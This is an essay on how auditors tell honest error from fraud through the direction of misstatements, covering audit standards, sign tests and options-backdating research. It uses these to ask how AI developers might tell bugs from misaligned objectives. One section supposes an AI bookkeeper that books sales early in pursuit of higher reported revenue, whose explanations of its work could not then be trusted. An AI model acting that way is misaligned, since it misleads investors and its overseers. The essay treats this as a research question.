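# Error, fraud and the direction of mistakes: what auditing can teach about telling AI bugs from misaligned objectives

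## Error, fraud and the question of intent in an audit

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's published accounts, which its managers prepare and investors and lenders rely on. An outside accountant, the auditor, gathers evidence such as invoices, bank confirmations and explanations from staff, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the applicable accounting rules. Auditors do not check every transaction. They often test a sample and use it to estimate how much is wrong in the rest. They aim for "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

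Auditors look for misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whatever the cause. The difference may lie in an amount, in how the company classifies an item, or in what it discloses. In auditing, an error is an unintentional misstatement, while fraud is an intentional act that results in a misstatement. Either can produce the same wrong figure, so auditors look for clues beyond the figure. One clue is direction, since misstatements that all favour the company's managers arouse more suspicion than misstatements that go in different directions. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. When a system gives wrong answers, they cannot tell from the answers alone whether the software has a defect or the system is pursuing a goal that nobody meant it to have.

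### The same entry with different histories

Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December. It sells a customer $40,000 of parts, which leave the warehouse on 4 January. Under the company's accounting rules, the sale belongs to January, but the ledger shows it on 28 December. Revenue is therefore $40,000 too high in the old year and too low by the same amount in the new one.

When a January sale is recorded in December, a clerk may have entered the order date instead of the dispatch date, or a sales manager who was $30,000 short of his annual target may have told the clerk to put the sale in December. The entry is identical in both cases, and an auditor who compares it with the dispatch note will find the misstatement and propose the same correction. The ledger doesn't show why the entry was made, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as an email, the clerk's recollection, the terms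 of the manager's bonus, or the discovery that other January sales were also moved.

The current international standard is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 240 (Revised), The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit* (2025), issued in July 2025 for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Its definitions appear in the Malaysian edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The standard distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional. It formally defines fraud more narrowly, as an intentional act by managers, board members, employees or outsiders "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage".

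The extra words matter when a manager gives the same order openly because he honestly but mistakenly believes that a sale counts once the customer has signed. He meant to book the sale in December but did not mean to misstate anything. If the only test were whether he acted on purpose, his order might look like fraud. Because fraud also requires deception, his order is instead an error about the rules. A person who enters a wrong figure commits fraud only if they intend the figure to be wrong, as well as intending to enter it.

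The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), one of two bodies that write auditing standards in the United States, sets those for public companies. Under its current standard, *AS 2401*, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough or of such a kind that a reasonable investor would care. The PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes possible amendments to AS 2401 and possible alignment with ISA 240 (Revised). In late 2026 the staff were still developing a project plan, and the board had listed no proposal on fraud.

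The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets audit standards for private companies and non-profit organisations. Its standards board approved a new fraud standard, SAS 151, in August 2026. According to the AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026), the standard applies to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, though audit firms may adopt it earlier. It adds requirements on matters such as whistleblower programmes and on what auditors do once they suspect fraud, but it does not change the definition of fraud.

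### What changes when a misstatement may be deliberate

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the American standard on how auditors of public companies evaluate what they have found, an auditor who has discovered the December sale cannot assume that it is an isolated occurrence, whether it was the clerk's error or the manager's fraud. A slip by a tired clerk suggests more slips of the same sort, so she might look at other entries from that week and ask why nobody caught the mistakes.

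She must also consider whether the misstatement might be a sign of fraud. If she believes that it is or might be intentional, and its effect could be material or is hard to work out, she has to collect further evidence on whether fraud has occurred or is likely to have occurred. She does not need proof of intent before she acts. Auditors do not make legal determinations of whether fraud has occurred, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text makes explicit, so she decides how much more evidence to examine and whose statements to accept.

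When a misstatement may be intentional, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider what it implies about the integrity of managers or employees and how it affects the rest of her work. If senior management is involved, even a small misstatement may point to a more pervasive problem. The auditor then reassesses the risk of fraud and how it affects which tests to run, when to run them, and on how many items. She also reconsiders whether the company's internal controls work and whether people may have colluded, since collusion would undermine the evidence they gave her. If she learns that fraud or another illegal act may have occurred, she must determine her further duties, including those under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

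The clerk's slip is evidence about one clerk and one procedure, but the manager's order is evidence about someone who also supplies estimates, answers the auditor's questions and gives instructions to other clerks. In a company with sales of $500 million, an investor would probably not care about $40,000 recorded in the wrong week, but the auditor should care that someone whose explanations she has been accepting was willing to move it.

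Fraud is also harder to find than error, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text. Procedures that work well for detecting error may fail to detect fraud. Fraud by managers is harder to catch than fraud by other employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else. For example, if a clerk mistypes a date, the true dispatch note is still in the file, but a manager committing fraud can have someone replace the note.

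Much of the evidence about intent comes from how people behave around the figures. The PCAOB lists matters that should make an auditor revisit her assessment of fraud risk: documents that are missing or seem to have been altered, last-minute adjustments that significantly affect results, vague or implausible answers, tips about alleged fraud, and managers who deny her access to records or staff. None of these proves fraud, because offices lose documents for innocent reasons and honest people give vague answers about transactions they barely remember. But someone who only mistyped a date has no reason to hide the dispatch note, so hiding it is stronger evidence of intent than the wrong date.

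### How researchers establish intent afterwards

Estimating how often wrong figures are deliberate requires a large collection of cases with known causes. Researchers usually start with restatements, which are companies' public corrections of accounts they have already issued. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, compiled 2,705 restatement announcements from January 1997 to June 2006. Its list mixed honest mistakes with deliberate misstatements.

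Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, proposed a way to separate errors from irregularities, their term for intentional misstatements. They drew on earlier research, their own reading of many announcements, and the advice that lawyers, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) give to company boards that suspect deliberate misreporting. They check for variants of the words "fraud" and "irregularity", an enforcement action by the SEC, and an investigation into the company's accounting. The classification does not depend on whether the original figures were too high or too low.

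The best-known figures from this method appear in a 2017 paper by Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Wenyu Wang, which Fang (2021) attached to a letter to the SEC. The paper reports that the method classifies 73.6% of the GAO restatements as unintentional and 26.4% as intentional. Those percentages may describe a larger dataset than the one Hennes, Leone and Miller used in their 2008 study. *Error and irregularity restatement data* explains that the dataset they later posted includes restatements from 2002 to 2006 that were not available when they began that study. Fang and her co-authors found a similar split in their own sample when they counted company-quarters instead of announcements, with intentional misstatements in 1.21% of company-quarters and unintentional ones in 2.75%. Fang thinks these numbers are probably too low, because many accounting errors go unnoticed or companies correct them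 quietly.

Hennes and colleagues checked their classification against lawsuits and share prices. Most of the restatements they had classed as irregularities led to class action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one of those classed as errors did. Share prices fell by about 14% on the announcement of an irregularity and by about 2% on the announcement of an error.

These large differences show that the method sorts restatements into groups that investors and lawyers also treat very differently. They are weaker evidence of what managers intended, because the checks are not independent of the labels. An announcement that contains the word "fraud" will frighten shareholders and attract their lawyers whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Fang and her co-authors acknowledge that, under the method, deliberate and honest misstatements are "what the 'policeman' says" they are. A successful fraud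 would count as an error if nobody investigated it and the company later corrected the figure without comment.

The share of restatements classed as fraud depends on who decides, and it falls under a stricter test. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) compared the same GAO list with the record of government action and found that 89.4% of its events led to no fraud charges from the SEC or the Department of Justice. By that count about one restatement in ten involves fraud, against roughly one in four under the method of Hennes and colleagues. Both counts may be careful, because companies and regulators open investigations more readily than prosecutors bring charges, and a misstatement can be deliberate without anyone being able to prove it.

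Formal charges are also a biased sample. Karpoff and colleagues cite research finding that a company's distance from SEC offices and the career concerns of SEC lawyers influenced which cases drew the agency's attention. They also found that restatements often come after other news of the misconduct. In cases that ended in SEC enforcement, shares lost an average of about 8% of their value at the restatement announcements on the GAO list, but about 50% at the other announcements about the same cases. The 14% fall for irregularities therefore probably understates what deliberate misstatement cost shareholders.

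Despite these faults, researchers can use labels of this kind to test whether one-sided misstatements are more often deliberate. The people who made the labels did not consider the direction of a misstatement, so the test does not assume its own answer.

### From the ledger to the AI system

Suppose an AI system keeps the company's ledger, and some January sales are again recorded in December. (For software and AI, "error" here means any wrong output, because the auditor's meaning would assume the mistake was unintentional.) At least three explanations are possible.

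The system may have a bug, which is a software defect that makes it behave in ways its makers did not intend, with no goal behind the behavior. For example, a routine that converts times between zones might record a shipment from the early hours of 1 January in the previous year.

The AI system may have a misaligned objective, meaning a goal its developers did not intend. In that case, it would assign sales to December because it has come to pursue higher reported revenue, and doing so raises the year's total.

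The system may instead have a trained-in lean, which is a directional bias that training has produced without the system pursuing the favoured outcome as a goal. A bias is directional when errors favour one party or outcome more than balanced errors would. If human reviewers approved early bookings more readily than late ones during training, the system could learn to book sales early without aiming to raise reported revenue. The nearest human equivalent is a clerk who learned the job in an office where everyone books sales on the order date, and who has never thought about the annual target.

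A bug, a lean and a misaligned objective call for different responses, as the clerk and the manager do. Developers can repair a faulty date routine and move on. For a lean, they need to re-examine the training data and what the reviewers rewarded. A misaligned objective gives them reason to doubt the system's other work, including its explanations of what it did, just as a manager's order gives the auditor reason to doubt everything else the manager has said.

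Yet the December entries could be identical in all three cases. An auditor can question the manager, read his email and look up his bonus. Developers can look at how they trained the system and try to examine its internal workings, but they usually have more of its outputs than any other evidence. The direction of wrong outputs is also comparatively easy to measure. Could the direction of an AI system's errors reveal whether a bug, a misaligned objective or a trained-in lean produced them?

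## What auditors infer when misstatements favour one side

The auditor can infer little about intent from a single misstatement, such as the January sale recorded in December. She learns more when she can compare several misstatements or judgments and knows which result the company's managers want. Paragraphs 24 to 27 of the PCAOB's AS 2810 cover this situation. She looks for management bias, which is a tendency for managers' judgments to favour a result they want, whether or not it amounts to fraud.

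### Corrections that go one way

Auditors report misstatements to managers during the audit so that the company can correct them. Suppose an auditor finds six. Three make profit too high by a total of $0.9 million, and three make it too low by the same amount, so the profit figure is right. If the managers correct only the three that make profit too low, reported profit will be $0.9 million too high.

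The PCAOB gives this selective correction as its first example of management bias, and the auditor has to find out why the managers left some misstatements in place. They may have respectable reasons, such as disagreeing with her about the accounting or thinking an amount too small to be worth correcting. But unlike the clerk who mistyped a date, they know about these misstatements, so the auditor only has to ask whether they accept that the figures are wrong and whether they want to mislead anyone.

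Managers can also accept every correction and still report the same profit. Suppose an auditor's findings would cut profit by $1.0 million. The managers agree, but a week later they bring her adjustments of their own that raise profit by $1.0 million. She then has to establish why nobody had found the misstatements behind those adjustments earlier, and what this implies about the managers' integrity and the risk of fraud. She also has to do further work in case other misstatements remain.

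The auditor needs to do that further work even if every new adjustment is correct. Managers who search the books only for corrections that raise profit, and stop once they have recovered the missing million, will leave in place any mistakes that overstate profit. Even if the original mistakes were honest and balanced out, the corrected accounts can then make the company look more profitable than it is.

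### Estimates that are each reasonable

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. Nobody can know at year end how many customers will fail to pay, how many products will come back under warranty, or how long a machine will last. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019), the PCAOB argued for rewriting its rules on estimates because they involve subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement, which make them susceptible to management bias. The board was still reminding auditors of this six years later, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025).

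The auditor judges an estimate against the evidence, which may support a range of reasonable amounts. If the company's figure lies outside the range, the misstatement is the difference between that figure and the nearest reasonable amount. If it lies inside, the PCAOB ordinarily does not treat it as a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a somewhat different figure. Managers can therefore push every estimate in the direction they prefer without any of them counting as a misstatement.

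Suppose a company has five estimated costs, and the reasonable range for each extends $0.5 million either side of the auditor's best figure.

| Estimated cost | Auditor's best figure | Reasonable range | Company's figure | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid customer bills | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Warranty claims | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| Unsaleable stock | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
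| Wear on machinery | 6.0 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| A pending lawsuit | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Total | 14.0 | | 12.0 | +2.0 |

An auditor who took the estimates one at a time would find nothing to correct, yet together they raise profit by $2.0 million. Under paragraph 27, if each estimate is reasonable but the differences from the best-supported figures together increase earnings or increase a loss, she has to evaluate whether managers may be biased. If she identifies bias, she adds its effect to that of any uncorrected misstatements and considers whether the total is material. She also considers whether her assessment of fraud risk still holds. Before a 2010 revision, the PCAOB rule already had auditors consider whether individually reasonable estimates might indicate bias.

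The international standard on estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), takes a similar approach. Its full text appears in the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019), which adopts it for the Philippines. According to its guidance, bias may not be visible in any one account, only when the auditor considers a group of estimates or several years together. The guidance also states that indicators of bias are not themselves misstatements.

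However, the two sets of rules can treat the table differently. Under ISA 540, if the evidence supports a single figure and not a range, any difference between that figure and the company's is a misstatement. An auditor who thought her evidence supported the single figures 3.0, 2.0, 1.8, 6.0 and 1.2 would record five misstatements totalling $2.0 million. Under the PCAOB's rule, she would ordinarily record none as long as each of the company's figures was reasonable, and their lean in one direction would affect her conclusions only through the evaluation of bias.

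### How surprising is five out of five?

Suppose the managers have no lean, so that each estimate is as likely to raise profit as to lower it, compared with the auditor's best figure. If the five estimates are independent, the probability that all five raise profit is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

This calculation is a sign test. It uses only the direction of each difference and ignores the size.

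The probability is 1/32 if the auditor named the direction before she looked, perhaps because the managers' bonuses depend on profit. If she would have been equally suspicious of five estimates that all lowered profit, she has to count that outcome too, which doubles the probability to 1/16, or about 6%. Managers sometimes want to report a lower profit, for example to keep something in reserve for a bad year. Someone who sees the pattern first can usually think of a motive to fit it, so 1/16 is the safer figure unless the auditor wrote down her expectation in advance.

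Independence is harder to secure, because the company may have used one sales forecast to estimate unpaid bills, warranty claims and unsaleable stock. If those three estimates always fall on the same side of the auditor's figures, they count as one, so the five estimates give her only three independent observations and the probability that all five raise profit is 1/8. If all five depend on the same forecast, the probability is 1/2.

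The sign test also leaves out a detail that looks important: every estimate in the table is close to the edge of its range. If honest estimates fell evenly across the range, only a tenth of them would raise profit by $0.4 million or more, and the probability of five in a row would be 1 in 100,000. The drop from 1 in 32 to 1 in 100,000 comes entirely from the extra assumption that honest managers' estimates are spread evenly, which nothing guarantees. The auditor's best figures could also be wrong. If she is more cautious than the business warrants, honest managers will look optimistic on every line. Even the sign test assumes that honest differences fall equally on both sides, and the next section examines that assumption.

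Another problem is that auditors who look at many companies should expect to see some one-sided patterns by chance. If an audit firm has 320 honest clients, each with five independent estimates, it should expect all five estimates to raise profit at ten of them. If it treated that pattern as proof of bias, it would wrongly accuse those ten companies.

### From a lean to an intention

Even if the auditor gets past these difficulties and concludes that the managers lean towards higher profit, she still doesn't know whether they meant to mislead anyone. ISA 540 defines management bias as a lack of neutrality in preparing information, and the AASC text states that it can be intentional or unintentional. It becomes fraudulent "where there is intention to mislead".

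The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. If managers who lean towards profit always produce five estimates out of five that raise it, the pattern in the table is 32 times as probable with a lean as without one. A finance director who shades the estimates to earn her bonus produces this pattern, but so does one who sincerely believes that customers will pay and the lawsuit will fail. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the direction of the estimates doesn't help the auditor choose between them.

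The American rules are consistent with this limit. An auditor who finds a one-sided pattern has to consider whether it indicates bias. If she identifies a possible bias in estimates, AS 2401 requires her to evaluate whether the circumstances behind it create a risk of material misstatement due to fraud. The PCAOB's example is information suggesting that managers might order adjustments to reach an earnings target. Evidence of such an order would distinguish the two finance directors, because the optimist might set every estimate low but would have no reason to work backwards from a target profit.

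The auditor also can't settle the matter by trusting people she has known for years. Staff of the SEC's chief accountant warn in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that even a "trust but verify" attitude may be a source of bias if it rests on a belief that managers are honest. An auditor with that belief can explain away each estimate in the table. The rules instead require her to do more work without deciding in advance what she will find.

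### Estimates that swing between years

A company whose misstatements always raise profit is comparatively easy to spot. But managers may prefer steady results, and then they need to overstate profit in some years and understate it in others.

Suppose the auditor's best figures give the company a profit of $20 million last year and $16 million this year. Last year the managers set each of the five costs $0.4 million above her best figure, which took $2.0 million off profit. This year they set each cost $0.4 million below it, which added $2.0 million. Every estimate was within its reasonable range. If each estimate affects only its own year, the company reports $18 million both times, and investors see no decline.

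Over the two years, five estimates lowered profit and five raised it, so the auditor would see no bias if she only counted directions. She sees the pattern only when she compares the direction of each year's estimates with what the managers needed that year. If she had predicted both years' directions in advance and the ten estimates were independent, the probability that all ten would match would be 1/1,024.

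Paragraph 27 requires the auditor to ask whether managers are using estimates to reach a desired result when those estimates sit together at one end of the range in one year and at the other end in the next. The PCAOB mentions offsetting earnings that were higher or lower than expected. If the economy improved sharply between the two year-ends, honest managers might have moved from caution to confidence on all five estimates at once. The auditor would then expect outside evidence of the improvement, such as customers paying faster, and would wonder why the managers became more confident in a year when their own profits fell.

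### Looking back at old estimates

So far the auditor has measured the lean against her own best figures, which may be poor. In its 2018 reasoning, as published by the SEC, the PCAOB raised a concern that auditors anchor on managers' estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. Its inspections had repeatedly found deficiencies in this area. If the auditor starts from the company's $2.6 million for unpaid bills and adjusts it a little, her best figure might be $2.7 million instead of $3.0 million, and most of the lean would disappear from her calculations. More recently, ACCA, an accountancy body, told the IAASB (2026) that auditors had clearly increased their focus on estimates since the revision of ISA 540, although this is partly the profession describing itself.

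Auditors can judge some estimates better once the outcome is known. By the following December, for example, customers have either paid or not paid. AS 2401 therefore includes a retrospective review, in which the auditor compares the previous year's estimates with what happened and considers whether the differences suggest bias. The PCAOB directs her to estimates in significant accounts and disclosures where she has already assessed a risk of fraud. The results help her assess this year's judgments.

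An estimate can be reasonable when it is made and still turn out wrong, though. If the company expected $2.6 million of unpaid bills and ended up with $3.4 million, a large customer may have collapsed in June for reasons nobody could have foreseen in December. Under both American and international rules, the review is not meant to reopen judgments that were appropriate on the information available at the time. But under ISA 540, the difference between an estimate and its outcome may be a misstatement if it arises from information that managers had, or could reasonably have obtained, when they finalised the accounts. So the auditor would want to know whether the customer was already missing payments in December.

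Bad luck can also affect several estimates at once. A recession leaves bills unpaid and stock unsold in the same year, and makes forecasts look too hopeful. The AASC text allows the review to cover several periods, which helps because luck should change from year to year. If the company underestimated its costs in a boom, a recession and the recovery afterwards, the economy is a weak explanation. Even then, the finance director may just be consistently optimistic. Some estimates never produce an observable outcome, so the auditor must rely on her own judgment for those.

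The revised international fraud standard ties the retrospective review more closely to the search for bias across all the estimates. Under the Australian version, issued by that country's audit standards board (AUASB), an auditor who finds indicators of possible management bias evaluates whether they may represent a risk of fraud. In doing so, she considers the evidence from that review and re-evaluates the estimates as a whole.

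### Stock options with convenient dates

In one well-documented case, a pattern of many small advantages to one side helped expose deliberate conduct. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. American companies usually set that price equal to the market price on the day they granted the option, so an executive gained if the share price was low that day.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 today but traded at $40 six weeks ago. The company grants an executive options on 100,000 shares today, but backdates them by writing the earlier date on the documents. He can now buy at $10 below the market price, an advantage worth $1 million. Under the accounting rules of the time, the company should have recorded that $1 million as an expense, but the false date makes the expense appear to be zero. Here the one-sided pattern is in the dates rather than the amounts,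 and it favours executives.

If companies often chose dates in this way, share prices should tend to fall before the recorded grant dates and rise afterwards. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes how researchers came to suspect backdating. In 1997 David Yermack reported that share returns were more than 2% above normal in the 50 trading days after 620 option grants to chief executives. He thought executives were arranging to receive options shortly before good news, which would be self-serving but would mean the grant dates were genuine.

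Erik Lie's 2005 study of 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002 found abnormally low returns before the grants and abnormally high returns afterwards, a pattern that had strengthened over time. Even the part of the share-price movement that came from the market as a whole was negative before the grants and positive after them, which counted against Yermack's explanation. Executives may know when their own company will announce good news, but predicting a rise in the whole market would take unusual forecasting ability. Lie concluded that, unless executives had this ability, companies must have chosen some of the grant dates after the fact. Other research on executives' share trading suggested that some of them could predict the market, so the direction of the price movements had not settled the question.

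A change in the law provided a better test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC, but from that date they had only two business days. Executives were still as free to arrange grants ahead of good news, but companies had very little time to look back for a day when the share price was low. If backdating caused the pattern, it should therefore shrink under the new deadline.

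Abnormal returns around grants did shrink under the new rule. Heron and Lie examined 3,735 grants to chief executives from the 27 months after the change, leaving out those that seemed to follow a fixed yearly schedule. Among companies in a common database, the abnormal return from January 2000 until the rule took effect was roughly six times as large in the week before a grant, and five times as large in the week after, as it was under the new rule.

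The remaining pattern depended on how long executives took to report. Heron and Lie found no abnormal returns for grants reported within one day. For those reported after two days, they found a small dip on the grant date and a rise the day after. The pattern was stronger for the roughly one-fifth of grants that missed the legal deadline. Investors' greater watchfulness after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom might explain a general decline in abuse, but not why late reports looked worse than prompt ones in the same period. A talent for forecasting doesn't explain the difference either, since a good forecaster has no need to file late.

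Heron and Lie later used the direction of the returns to estimate how common backdating was. Their 2009 paper, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, covered 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies from 1996 to 2005. They subtracted the return in the 20 trading days before each grant from the return in the 20 trading days after it. With honest dates, about half of these differences should be positive, but 57% were.

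Their method is a close relative of the sign test. Let *p* be the fraction of grants that companies manipulated, and assume that all of those show a positive difference. The remaining 1 − *p* are honest, and half of them show a negative one. The total fraction of negative differences, *q*, is therefore (1 − *p*)/2, which rearranges to

*p* = 1 − 2*q*.

This gave an estimate of 13.6% for all grants. To check the assumption about honest dates, Heron and Lie replaced the actual grant dates with random ones from several months earlier or later at the same companies. Only 48% of the differences were positive for these random dates, so assuming an even split, if anything, made the estimate slightly too low.

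Here too, the estimates were lower where companies had less opportunity to backdate. Heron and Lie estimated that 23.0% of unscheduled grants priced at the market were manipulated before the two-day rule and 10.0% afterwards. Under the new rule, the share was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for late ones. It was 0.3% for grants reported within one day, which companies had almost no chance to backdate. Executives could still have timed those grants to precede good news, so the low figure suggests that such timing accounted for little of the pattern.

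Heron and Lie had tens of thousands of grant dates, a benchmark drawn from the same companies, and a rule that removed the opportunity for manipulation on a known day. An auditor with five estimates has none of these advantages. Even Heron and Lie's evidence is little help in judging a single grant. They estimated that 13.6% of all grants were manipulated and showed a price movement that favoured the executive, while another 43.2% were honest and showed one by chance. Someone who judged a grant to be manipulated only because the price movement favoured the executive would be right roughly 24% of the time.

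Investigators established what had happened at particular companies by examining how each had chosen its grant dates. In June 2003, two years before Lie's article, the SEC alleged that the administrator of Peregrine Systems' option plan had looked back over the days between quarterly board meetings and declared the one with the lowest share price the grant date. According to the complaint, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result. At Mercury Interactive, an SEC inquiry led investigators to 49 backdated grants. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of the companies in their sample, about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant, but their method could not identify which ones.

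## Honest errors and software bugs that lean one way

The sign test in the previous section assumes that without bias, mistakes raise profit about as often as they lower it. Heron and Lie could check the equivalent assumption for stock options by drawing random dates at the same companies. Auditors have no collection of misstatements known to be honest. But from the late 1970s, researchers recorded the direction of the misstatements in audit firms' files.

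### Which way the misstatements ran

One early study supports the assumption. In 1982 Hylas and Ashton reported on 281 misstatements that had required corrections in 152 audits by a single large firm. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, write that the study found the effects on income evenly divided between overstatements and understatements. The most common causes were problems with staff, such as inexperience, and transactions recorded in the wrong period. Wrong-period mistakes can easily go either way, since a clerk who records a January sale in December one year may record a December sale in January the next.

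Individual accounts look different. A 1981 study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter covered 55 audits of accounts receivable (the money customers owe) and 26 of inventory. Most of the errors in receivables were overstatements, while those in inventory were more evenly balanced. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (1988), the median audit of receivables had errors in 2.4% of items, compared with 15.4% for inventory. These rates are probably higher than normal, because the researchers used records with enough errors to study. All the records came from one audit firm, and the researchers asked others to repeat the work.

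Honest errors can overstate receivables more often than they understate them. If a customer pays a $500 bill and the clerk forgets to record the payment, the ledger still shows $500 when the right figure is zero, so the item is overstated by 100%. Many of the receivables in these audits were overstated by exactly 100%, and the National Research Council's report suggests unrecorded payments as a possible cause.

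A clerk who forgets to record a sale makes the opposite mistake and leaves receivables too low. But the forgotten sale has no entry in the ledger, so an auditor who picks entries from the ledger can't pick it. Dollar-unit sampling, a common method, gives each item a chance of selection in proportion to its recorded amount, so an item recorded at zero has no chance unless the auditor examines such items separately. An early version, which Kenneth Stringer developed for the audit firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, assumed that every error was an overstatement.

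Errors in accounts payable, the bills a company has yet to pay, tend to lean the other way. In *An Empirical Study of Error Characteristics in Accounting Populations*, Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985) examined errors from audits of 20 companies over five years and found that payables tended to be understated. An unrecorded bill would have that effect. But Caster and his co-authors cite a 1998 study by Chan and Mo in which local Chinese companies in Hong Kong tended to overstate their payables, because they had to pay for purchases in advance and their control systems did not allow for it.

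Errors that lean one way in an account don't always change profit. When the clerk forgets the $500 payment, receivables are $500 too high and cash is $500 too low, so profit is still correct. If he forgets a $500 electricity bill instead, expenses are too low and profit is $500 too high. An auditor who wants to know whether the managers gain from a set of errors therefore has to work out how each one affects profit. If she only counts overstated accounts, she may find errors that lean one way without benefiting anyone.

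### Why the studies disagree

The largest body of evidence contradicts the even split that Hylas and Ashton found. In *Does auditing reduce bias in financial reporting?*, Kinney and Martin (1994) combined nine data sets from more than 1,500 audits. The corrections overwhelmingly reduced earnings and net assets. The total correction averaged two to eight times the smallest amount that would have made the accounts materially wrong. Kinney and Martin concluded that, without audits, these companies would have tended to report materially inflated profits.

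Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between counting misstatements and adding them up. Suppose an auditor finds ten misstatements, five that raise profit by $300,000 each and five that lower it by $100,000 each. A sign test would show no bias, but together they overstate profit by $1.0 million. The total correction can therefore reduce profit at company after company even when half of all misstatements understate it.

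The direction of errors also varies with the strength of a company's controls. Wright and Wright (1996) collected 368 audit adjustments from 186 audits. The adjustments corrected 731 misstatements in individual accounts. Assets and liabilities were more often understated where controls were weak and more often overstated where controls were strong. Weak controls also went with more routine errors, so transactions may have dropped out of the records altogether, leaving both assets and liabilities too low. The overstatements under strong controls are harder to explain, because optimistic managers might overstate assets but would have no reason to overstate liabilities.

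A company that improves its controls could see its misstatements change direction even though nobody's intentions have changed. An auditor who compared the periods before and after might wrongly suspect the managers of misconduct.

None of these studies gives a baseline for honest error alone, because they don't separate honest misstatements from deliberate ones. Caster and colleagues think this is probably because auditors report very little fraud and often can't tell whether a misstatement was intentional. Kinney and Martin's figures may therefore include a good deal of management bias. Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *What client and auditor attributes are associated with auditors' decision*, found that downward corrections to income were more likely at companies with higher discretionary accruals, a rough estimate of how much profit depends on managers' accounting choices rather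 than on cash received. This is what one would expect if managers' choices caused some of the lean. An auditor who used Kinney and Martin's figures as her picture of honest error would treat that bias as normal and find it harder to detect in her own client.

### Looking harder on one side

Researchers who study audit files see only the misstatements that auditors caught. If auditors are better at catching overstatements than understatements, the files will contain more overstatements even when both are equally common.

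Researchers can measure this by planting errors. Auditors often check receivables by sending confirmations, letters asking customers whether the recorded balance is right. Warren (1974) altered about 70% of a sample of accounts at the Michigan State University Credit Union, raising some balances and lowering others by 5% or 10%, and then sent confirmations. He found that people responded differently depending on whether the mistake favoured them.

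Four later studies also planted errors. According to Caster and colleagues, all five studies planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, and in each the replies revealed more of the overstatements. A customer who owes $900 will probably object to a letter that says he owes $1,000, but if it says $800, he may not check it carefully or may decide to keep quiet. In one study, replies revealed only 47% of the planted errors.

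A small calculation shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose the books contain 100 overstatements and 100 understatements, and that customers report 60 of the first and 34 of the second, which makes 47% overall. The auditor sees 94 errors, of which 64% are overstatements. More generally, let *s* be the true share of overstatements, *a* the chance of detecting an overstatement and *b* the chance of detecting an understatement. The share of overstatements among the detected errors is

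*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If errors were equally likely to go either way, as the sign test assumes, five independent errors would have about a 3% chance of all being overstatements. If 64% of detected errors are overstatements, that chance rises to about 11%. An auditor with ten honest clients, each with five such errors, should then expect to see this pattern about once.

The same correction can be used to estimate the true ratio from the observed one. If the files show three overstatements for every understatement, and these detection rates apply, the true ratio is 3 × 34/60, or 1.7 to 1, which still leans toward overstatement, but much less. However, *a* and *b* are unknown for most audit tests. Caster and colleagues point out that checking the cash that customers pay later might catch more of the understatements that confirmations miss, but they knew of no study that had tested this.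 They also note that researchers knew almost nothing about whether the methods used to check inventory were biased, so the balance that Johnson and colleagues found in inventory errors could be misleading.

Auditors also choose where to look. In an experiment published in 2001, Barron, Pratt and Stice found that auditors planned more work when the likely misstatement was an overstatement, because they thought they were more likely to be sued. Investors who buy shares because of inflated profits can lose a lot of money, and few people sue when a company turns out to be healthier than its accounts suggested. According to the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, a practising auditor, M. O. Festge, objected in 1979 that an early study of errors in one firm's files might reflect what that firm's auditors had been trying to find.

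Tax inspectors have the opposite interest. When the US Internal Revenue Service examines a company's expenses, it looks for deductions the company should not have claimed. Most of the items it samples turn out to be allowable, and nearly all of the rest are overstated expenses, which make taxable profit too low. So an auditor and a tax inspector could both draw up accurate lists of mistakes from the same books, even if the auditor listed only mistakes that inflate profit and the inspector only mistakes that reduce it.

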